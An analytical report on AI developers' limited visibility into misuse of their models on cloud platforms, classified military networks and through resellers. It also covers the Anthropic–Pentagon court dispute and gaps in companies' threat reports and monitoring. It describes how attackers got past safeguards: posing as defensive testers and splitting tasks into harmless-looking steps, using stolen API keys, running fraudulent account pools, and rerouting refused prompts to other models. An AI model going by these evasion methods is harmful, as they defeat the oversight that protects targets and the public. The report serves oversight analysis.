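A developer can also learn from complaints. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem after hearing of it. The prompts may well have been about dangerous pathogens, which are a routine subject at the CDC but would cause alarm almost anywhere else. Such complaints show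 a developer where its safeguards are too strict but not where they are too loose, because a user who gets forbidden help has no reason to complain.

Cloud companies also run separate regions for sensitive work, such as AWS GovCloud (US), which serves government agencies and companies in regulated industries. AWS began offering Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock there on 1 September 2026, and noted that Anthropic's extra rules on retention and safety review apply to the model wherever customers use it (AWS 2026). AWS didn't specify who reviews GovCloud content. If the rules match those for the rest of Bedrock, AWS does the review and Anthropic receives no content.

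Developers can see least on classified networks, which governments keep separate from the public internet. Anthropic makes models for national-security agencies, called Claude Gov, which the Department has used through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic hands the model to the Department or its main contractor and has no access after that. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores, so it can't count how many prompts looked risky, though an official with access to the scores could.

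| Setting | Runs the model | Could read the content | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency account bought from the developer | Developer | Developer, under its usual rules | Content and metadata |
| Agency account on a cloud-run service | Cloud company | Cloud company, if it keeps any | No content, with possible exceptions for some models |
| Claude in Bedrock on GovCloud | AWS | Probably AWS for Fable, nobody for ordinary models | Apparently no content |
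| Claude Gov on a classified network | The Department or its contractor | The Department | Whatever the Department or its contractor chooses to report |

### The raid in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the forces used Claude during the operation, through Anthropic's partnership with the defence software company Palantir.

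It isn't clear what Anthropic knew about this. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this, saying it hadn't discussed specific operations with the Department, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters.

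Under both accounts, Anthropic did not learn about the raid from its own monitoring. If the official was right, Anthropic had to ask a contractor what its model had been doing, whereas under Anthropic's version, the company may have known only what newspapers had reported.

The government later described in court what seems to be the same conversation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else. The government also didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Department that the company did not object to it.

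The raid worsened an existing dispute. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department had begun discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform for its staff. The Department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's terms. When the company refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to address sabotage by hostile suppliers. He also told Anthropic to keep providing Claude to the military for up to six months while the Department found a replacement.

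### What Anthropic told the judges

The Department justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic could interfere with its own models. In a 2 March memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also argued that Anthropic's contract terms would give the company a veto over operations.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Department had relied on two different laws. In April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them.

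Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, states that once the Department has deployed Claude in a classified system, Anthropic has "no visibility into how it is used" and cannot change it or shut it off. The brief quotes written declarations submitted as evidence, which state that Anthropic's staff can't log in to the Department's systems and that the company can't use or see any monitoring software running there. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) attributes these points about access to a March declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector.

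A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't send it updates. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving. Anthropic can influence how Claude behaves through training and can write limits into a contract, but it can't check whether anyone follows the contract.

The evidence for Anthropic's account is good, even though the company had a reason to play down its access, since it was defending itself against a charge of potential sabotage. False statements in such declarations can be prosecuted as perjury, and the government didn't produce evidence against Anthropic's declarations. By August the government had backed away from its claim about a hidden way into deployed models, and the California court treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

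The court found that Anthropic has no "direct visibility" into the Department's use, which doesn't rule out indirect knowledge. Michael pointed out that Anthropic engineers with security clearances might work on a deployed model. Anthropic replied that only the Department could give them access and that they would work under its supervision. An engineer fixing a fault might well see how officers were using Claude, but generally couldn't repeat classified details to colleagues who lacked clearances.

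Michael also claimed that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders wanted the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two bans. Anthropic denies asking for any role in approving operations. Even by Michael's account, Anthropic would have learned of a forbidden use only if the Department decided to call.

### Two courts, two results

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition of a supply chain risk in the law before her, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

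On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers manipulation by "any person". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it, even without a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she didn't think the law covered a contractor that was honest and open about enforcing its restrictions.

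The Department can therefore keep removing Claude and can stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

The two courts don't seem to disagree about what Anthropic can see. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning concerned what Anthropic does to Claude before delivery, so it didn't depend on the company having access afterwards.

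The ruling could still weaken safeguards on classified networks. Training is the main technical protection a developer has on a network it can't monitor. The Department can now treat training a model to refuse as grounds for excluding its developer. A company that wants defence contracts therefore has a reason to train its government models to refuse less, even though it may never find out how people use them.

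### What the other companies agreed to

By early May 2026 eight companies had agreed to supply AI on the Department's classified networks, according to Live in the Future's *Anthropic Was the Only AI on the Pentagon's Classified Networks*, a secondary account that contains some errors. The eight included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI. All eight accepted use for any lawful purpose.

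OpenAI has been the most open about its terms, publishing three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely resemble the restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop. When OpenAI announced its agreement in February, it also said that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would operate its own safety software there, and that employees with clearances would be involved. OpenAI expected these arrangements to let it check for itself whether the Department was respecting the limits.

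On paper, OpenAI therefore has far more visibility than Anthropic had. But its announcement left unclear how much its cleared employees can read and what they can tell the rest of the company. It also matters whether OpenAI could suspend the service if it and the Department disagreed about what counted as surveillance.

In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He had just lost the Department's business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. But outsiders can't show he was wrong, because they can't inspect the system.

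Google and xAI had published much less by May. In February, Axios reported that Google, xAI and OpenAI had agreed to exempt the Department's unclassified work from the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. A company that press reports didn't name signed a classified agreement and obtained a requirement for human oversight of missions in which AI acts with some autonomy.

| Developer | Published limits on classified use | Published monitoring or staff access |
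|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the ban | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | No access to prompts or risk scores |
| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | Its own safety software, and employees with clearances |
| Google | No comparable detail by May 2026 | No comparable detail by May 2026 |
| xAI | No comparable detail by May 2026 | No comparable detail by May 2026 |

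These summaries cover only what the companies chose to announce. The agreements are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether Google negotiated strong audit rights without announcing them, or whether OpenAI's rights have exceptions. We know more about Anthropic's arrangement than about the others mainly because Anthropic went to court.

### Why the GenAI.mil figures don't measure coverage

The Department has published some figures for GenAI.mil, which its staff use for unclassified work. According to Live in the Future, more than 1.3 million people had used the platform by May 2026, about five months after it opened. They had sent "tens of millions" of prompts and set up hundreds of thousands of agents.

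If "tens of millions" means 20 to 80 million, each user had sent an average of 15 to 62 prompts. That average is consistent with light use by everyone, but also with many people trying the platform once and leaving while a smaller group used it every day.

These figures can't be compared with the estimates of Claude's commercial usage, which are based on revenue and metered prices. A prompt might be one line or a 300-page manual, and an agent can send the model hundreds of requests after a single instruction. The figure of 1.3 million also seems to count everyone who has ever used the platform, while companies often report weekly or monthly users.

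The published totals don't separate Gemini from ChatGPT or Grok, so they don't show how much of any developer's usage comes from the Department. They also leave out classified networks, where the most sensitive work happens. Classified use could be a tiny share of all prompts and still include some of the most consequential ones.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A host can also struggle to find out what a government is doing on its servers. In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, but it acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

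That August the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance unit, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review. In September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had switched off some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

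The reviewers did this using Microsoft's own business records, including accounts and internal messages, without opening the ministry's files. The records contained information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith credited the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments to the customer.

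Metadata helped Microsoft confirm a specific allegation, but only after journalists had made it. Microsoft's finding of "no evidence" in May was weak because it hadn't been able to look at most of what would have settled the question. Microsoft at least operated the servers and had records of what the ministry bought, but a developer whose model runs on someone else's classified network might not have even that much information.

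### When the customer breaks the developer's rules legally

Using the bank's account to break into another organisation's network is plainly misuse, but the Department might do the same thing as part of an authorised operation. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Department's work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. An Anthropic reviewer who could read one of the Department's prompts would still need to know who had authorised the work before judging whether it was misuse.

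Misuse is harder to define when a customer follows the law but breaks the developer's policy. Suppose an intelligence analyst gives Claude location records that an agency bought from a data broker and asks for a list of everyone who attended three protests. If no law forbids this, the Department could call it a lawful use, while Anthropic might call it mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei argued in an email to the Department that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, and that existing law wasn't written to deal with them. Searching millions of records used to take a lot of people, which limited what an agency could do even where the law allowed it, but AI models remove much of that limit.

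The Department's strongest reply is that Congress and the courts should decide what the military may do, rather than Anthropic, which nobody elected. The official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic's bans had large grey areas, and that the Department couldn't negotiate over every use. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, who studies military AI, told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans".

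Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on military robots, was less charitable in the same article. He suggested that the government might want to use the models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and might be calling these uses a grey area to avoid saying so. But he also acknowledged that surveillance may be very hard to define once a model can search any large collection of data.

A ban on autonomous weapons is clearer, since it covers systems that choose and attack targets without human supervision. But Asaro pointed to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli military systems that reportedly use AI to produce long lists of targets for a person to approve. A model that produced such a list would not meet a strict definition of an autonomous weapon, but if the person approved each target in a few seconds, the decision would rest mostly on the model's output.

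This makes government misuse hard to count even with full access. The protest search would seriously violate Anthropic's policy but might not be misuse under an agreement that allowed every lawful use. Two developers with identical government traffic could therefore report very different amounts of misuse.

### Who could check instead

The Department has good reasons to keep developers from reading its prompts. A military planner's questions could reveal the target of a planned attack or the identity of an informant. If Anthropic kept copies of these prompts, foreign spies would have a second place to steal them from. The Department also named Anthropic's foreign employees as a risk, though Anthropic responded that many leading AI companies employ foreign nationals.

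The military also needs to know that a supplier won't withdraw a tool halfway through an operation. Amodei has accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But these reasons mostly concern what a company should see. They are much weaker reasons to keep the same records from cleared investigators elsewhere in the government.

The Department's inspector general, who investigates waste and abuse within it, has staff with security clearances who could read a sample of the prompts that Claude Gov scored as high risk and some it scored as harmless. They could also look up the legal authority behind each request, which a developer would rarely know. Their review would be a better check on the protest search than anything Anthropic could do with the text alone.

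The president can dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025, which limits the office's independence. Congressional committees are more independent but rely heavily on what the Department tells them. When Hegseth designated Anthropic, the law required him to decide that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to notify Congress. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, his letters to the committees didn't describe any alternatives he had considered.

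Courts can demand evidence only after someone sues, and people under secret surveillance rarely know they have a reason to sue. Anthropic could sue because the government had punished it publicly.

The Department could also give developers totals from the risk scores, as cloud companies could for commercial traffic. A sudden rise in prompts about hacking might give away that an operation was about to begin, but yearly figures would reveal much less about timing, and the Department could share them only with developer employees who have clearances.

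## What published threat reports cover

Most of what the public knows about misuse of frontier models comes from threat reports, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish regularly. Nearly every case in them involves traffic that the reporting company could read. Cloud companies see traffic that developers can't, but they seem to have published much less about the misuse they find in it.

### Who publishes what

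Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 44 operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The count includes one operation for each of the seven Chinese AI companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. In one case, Russian spies used Claude to rebuild their malware whenever security software caught it. In another, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles.

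According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds cases through its detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public information. In the September report, Anthropic explains how it found each of the nine influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) included there. It found seven through its own detection or investigations. The other two started with tips, one from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group and one from OpenAI.

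Anthropic doesn't name Bedrock, Google's platform or Foundry as the route to Claude in any of the 44 cases. The report mostly mentions cloud companies because attackers rented ordinary servers from them. For example, one data thief used ten Amazon machines to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys. Anthropic also doesn't say what share of Claude's usage its investigators could search, so a reader can't tell whether attackers avoided using Claude through cloud platforms or Anthropic just couldn't see them there.

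OpenAI's reports have a similar focus. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) has 10 cases, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has eight. OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing, and October 2025. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes the misuse in the 2026 report as involving ChatGPT and related API access. OpenAI runs both, so someone who wrote scam messages with an OpenAI model on Azure would be unlikely to appear in these reports.

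Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for the victims. Mandiant's investigators can find signs of AI-written malware at a hacked company regardless of who hosts the model the attacker used. In May 2026, Google reported the first time it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about) that it believed was developed with AI.

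But starting from the victim also leaves gaps. Investigators usually can't tell from malware which model helped write it, let alone which company answered the request. Mandiant wouldn't hear about someone who used a model to plan dangerous research on biological viruses, because nobody would have been hacked.

Companies sometimes publish separate reports on a single case or campaign. Three are useful to compare because they involve different hosts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers misuse of Anthropic's own service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) covers misuse of OpenAI models on Azure. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the copying of Anthropic's models through both its own API and cloud companies.

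| Report | Cases | Services involved | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2025 | 1 | Azure OpenAI, and apparently Google Cloud | Microsoft's investigation and lawsuit |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 10 | OpenAI's own services | OpenAI's investigations |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1 | Anthropic's own service | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 3 | Anthropic's API and unnamed cloud platforms | Metadata, with some help from other companies |
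| OpenAI, February 2026 | 8 | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | OpenAI's investigations |
| Google, May 2026 | Grouped by theme | Gemini and other tools | Gemini traffic, break-ins and research |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | About 44 | Claude, with no cloud-run service named | Mostly Anthropic's monitoring, with some tips |

### Espionage on Anthropic's own service

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what turned out to be an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations, using Claude for most of the work, and succeeded in a few cases. They told Claude they were security staff running defensive tests and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.

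Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Anthropic knew which organisations to call because it had the attackers' requests, which showed whom they were targeting. If the same group had used an ordinary Claude model on Bedrock, no one would have had stored prompts from which to identify the 30 targets later.

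Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because the main evidence is private conversations that only Anthropic has read. The same is true of most cases in these reports. Some of the influence operations in the September report are easier to check, because the articles and posts are public.

### Stolen keys on Azure

The Azure case began in late July 2024, when Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft traced the keys to public websites, where the thieves had collected them. Developers sometimes leave a key in published code by mistake, and anyone who finds it can send requests at the customer's expense.

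The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, altered what the AI services would do and resold access, along with instructions for making harmful content. Among other things, buyers used the services to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

Microsoft sued ten people in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website connected to the group. When the filings became public in January, some members began blaming each other, which helped Microsoft investigate further. By February 2025 it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*.

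OpenAI trained the models, but it couldn't have found this group in its own traffic. The case might never have become public without Microsoft's investigation.

Microsoft also could see only part of the misuse. It alleged in its complaint that one defendant had software for using Google's cloud with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Only Google could have checked what people did with those keys.

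### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said these companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax collected about 13 million of them.

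The companies got access through resellers that run large pools of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic says the resellers spread their traffic across its API and third-party cloud platforms.

Anthropic connected the accounts to the three companies by comparing network addresses and request metadata. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same groups on their own platforms. Anthropic then gave other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities technical indicators, which are details that help them recognise an attacker.

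Anthropic could also see how MiniMax reacted, because it had a direct view of the traffic. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic didn't say how many of the 16 million exchanges went through cloud companies, or how it knew that any had. It had no direct access to requests on Bedrock or Google Cloud at the time. The cloud companies may have told it about suspicious accounts, or it may have traced the exchanges to them by investigating the resellers. It may instead have been referring to Foundry, where it runs Claude itself. If the 16 million includes only exchanges that Anthropic could read, the real total was higher.

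This case shows that resellers use cloud platforms as well as developers' own services, but it doesn't show how much.

### What a case count can show

One well-documented case is enough to establish that a kind of misuse happens, such as weapons builders using a commercial AI model. In the September report, Anthropic describes people in northern Yemen who used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. They test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

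The number of cases doesn't show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic says it picked the "most notable and novel" activity it found, so an ordinary scam had little chance of being included. One of the 44 cases in its report is about scams, while three of the eight entries in OpenAI's February list concern scams or romance fraud, but this difference doesn't show that scammers prefer ChatGPT.

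Changes over time are hard to interpret too. In February, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges from three companies copying Claude. In September, it reported more than 151 million from Alibaba alone between May and July. Copying may have increased, but Anthropic had also improved the classifiers that detect it.

The September report comes closest to a measurement in its coverage of biology. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have helped someone make a weapon. Because the search covered a fixed period and a defined group, Anthropic could repeat it and see whether the number had changed. But it couldn't cover content Anthropic had never received or had already deleted.

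Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This is more informative than the same finding would be for Opus, because of the June retention rule. But the rule had been in force for only about twelve weeks by the end of August, and Anthropic hasn't said how much Fable traffic its investigators searched.

### Where people go after a ban

A banned user may simply move to another service. The best evidence comes from a case that began in May 2026, when one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed changing the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such work can help people design vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous.

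The request came through a platform that served dozens of biologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a zero data retention (ZDR) service to hide the content of its users' requests. But its developers also used Claude outside that service to build the platform, and Anthropic probably learned much of what it knows from those conversations.

Anthropic banned the accounts and notified other affected AI developers and the authorities. The operator regained access within days, and the biologists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic doesn't name the partners, so they could be cloud companies or businesses that build products on Claude. The operator also changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' models.

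Anthropic knows all this because the operator came back to accounts that Anthropic could read. If the operator had moved all its work to a service Anthropic couldn't see, the ban would have looked like a complete success.

Other cases suggest that this kind of movement is common. Anthropic says that employees of Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, gave up on copying Fable's hacking abilities and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought both had weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

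### Whether banned-account figures include cloud customers

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It has also published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

These figures almost certainly leave out customers of Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators, and both depend on traffic that Anthropic doesn't receive from those services. Anthropic also has no accounts to close on those services. The figures could include some Foundry customers, because Anthropic runs Claude for them.

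The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of how many people the bans affect. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. In another case, a reseller used a single account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

Misuse of stolen keys may not appear in the figures, because cancelling a victim's key can stop a serious attack without adding to the ban total.

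### How companies warn each other

In an early example from February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had together found five state-linked hacking groups using OpenAI's services. The groups came from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and OpenAI closed their accounts. Microsoft already tracked these groups through its security business, so it could recognise users who might have looked ordinary to OpenAI.

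Developers now also warn their competitors. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after a ban, which led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots support for Kenya's government. Anthropic found that the dating-app studio was also using other companies' models and passed the details to those companies.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives companies a more formal way to do this. Amazon joined in 2024, so the three main cloud hosts are all members. In 2025 the Forum announced an agreement among its members to share information about threats and weaknesses in AI systems. The agreement makes warnings easier to send, but it doesn't show how often a host tells a developer about a particular customer.

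Neither of Anthropic's 2026 reports describes a case that began with a warning from a cloud company. There are innocent explanations for this. A cloud company might ask Anthropic not to mention its help, or its contracts may limit what it can say about customers.

Developers can warn hosts more easily, because hosts don't have to reveal anything. For several of the September cases, Anthropic published network addresses that the attackers used. AWS could check these against its own login records to find out whether the same people had used Bedrock.

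### Whether cloud customers pose less risk

The missing cloud traffic arguably doesn't matter much, because many cloud customers are established companies with little reason to write malware, and the cloud company can identify them if they do.

Anthropic's description of the copying campaigns gives some support for this. Anthropic named educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and did not list large companies. Most of the influence and surveillance cases in the September report also seem to involve people who opened accounts themselves, often with false details.

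But attackers can also use keys stolen from legitimate, paying customers, as they did in the Azure case. The September report describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties entirely on stolen keys. He switched between keys so that his requests blended in with those of their owners. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a data-theft group, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says that thieves like these keys partly because investigators will attribute the activity to the owner.

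The keys in Anthropic's cases came from its own customers, so these cases don't directly measure theft on cloud-run services, but they do suggest how it could happen there. In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full administrative control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. With that control, they could probably have switched on any AI models the cloud company sold and left the victim to pay the bill.

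Billing also doesn't prove who is using the model. Resellers pay with stolen or virtual cards. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious link to itself to resell access to Claude and OpenAI's models and collect the exchanges. Such a company could have a registered name and pay every invoice on time.

The average cloud customer is probably less likely to misuse a model than the average person with a free account, but attackers who steal access or pose as businesses could still make up a large share of the serious misuse on cloud services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could help show whether they do by publishing how many customers they suspended for misusing AI models, and how many of those customers had had their access stolen.

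## What safety frameworks and laws require developers to monitor

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could warn developers about the misuse they find, but neither their own safety frameworks nor the main AI laws require them to. Developers have promised to monitor their models after release, and rules in Europe and California require them to report the worst incidents. Almost all of these duties fall on the company that trained the model, even when another company runs it and only that company can see the requests.

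### A clause about other companies' servers

Anthropic's safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 2.2 (2025) grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 protections against misuse if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic has applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 and every later model of similar or greater ability.

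The policy set seven criteria for those protections. One required Anthropic to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. Another required it to decide in advance what evidence would show that risk was staying within accepted limits, and then to check regularly. Both mentioned keeping logs where necessary. The last required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the other six "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". A clause with the same wording applied to protecting the model's weights from theft.

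Bedrock is an environment of this kind, so Anthropic had to write down how it would monitor Opus 4 on servers whose traffic it couldn't read. A convincing account of how AWS's own classifiers monitored that traffic might have satisfied the clause, which didn't require Anthropic to get access to it. But Anthropic promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it couldn't show that it met the criteria.

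Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer contains the clause or an equivalent. The changelog for versions 3.1 to 3.4 doesn't mention outside hosts, so Anthropic almost certainly removed the clause in February, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old policy.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, still reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. But the policy no longer has a rule about outside hosts that the officer could apply to a contract with Amazon. Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It lists classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and threat intelligence among them, but not searching stored requests.

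The most ambitious monitoring promise in version 3.4 is about Anthropic itself, and the company makes no similar promise about customers. It plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

The policy also has no separate threshold for hacking. Version 2.2 listed hacking as a capability to keep assessing, and version 3.4 has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. The policy's formal categories therefore don't cover the thief who uses a bank's key to break into other companies, although Anthropic monitors for such people.

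Anthropic prepared for its June retention rule under a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) recorded that it had completed one of these goals, an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

### What the Risk Reports add

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe the protections on each publicly available model and how well they work, but it doesn't have to cover each channel separately.

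Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, shows that the company's real-time classifiers run on Bedrock and Google Cloud, at least for models with ASL-3 protections. AWS's documents leave open whether they run on Bedrock. Anthropic regularly sends identical sets of test prompts to its models on AWS, on Google Cloud and on its own platform to check that the classifiers block the same content on all three.

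This kind of test is a good way to catch a broken or outdated classifier. If Anthropic's own platform blocked all 200 test prompts and Bedrock blocked only 140, Anthropic would know something was wrong without seeing any customer requests. But the test uses only prompts that Anthropic already has, so it could miss a new jailbreak that an attacker used only on Bedrock.

The tests partly replace the deleted clause. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, or to track and report noteworthy changes. Anthropic could therefore stop testing on Bedrock, but it should then say so. This is a weaker obligation than having to show, before deploying on other companies' servers, that the protections work there.

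The February report also describes protections that don't depend on traffic. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works on many harmful questions, and more than 100 hackers a month have taken part on average. It also hires companies to search criminal forums for jailbreaks and leaked API keys. These methods help protect Bedrock as much as Anthropic's own API, because Anthropic can use a jailbreak found anywhere to improve its classifiers on every platform, but they can't find an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret.

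In 2025 Anthropic described offline monitoring, which searches past requests, as a way to find jailbreaks that people were really using. According to the February report, Anthropic had since "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because the results weren't actionable enough. Yet the June retention rule was meant to make such searches possible.

Part of the explanation is that the February passage covers only biological and chemical weapons, while the June rule also covered hacking. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the second Risk Report, says Anthropic had seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Still, the February report assumes that a novice building a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months,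 so stored requests should help find someone like that.

The August report also revealed a monitoring gap on systems that Anthropic could inspect. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Claude's answers exchanged about 133 million messages with it without the classifiers that block biological weapons requests. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's admission that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

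Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could still investigate afterwards. It used a newer model to review them and found no concerning misuse in the 62 flagged conversations that weren't part of authorised testing. It couldn't have done this for an ordinary Claude model on Bedrock.

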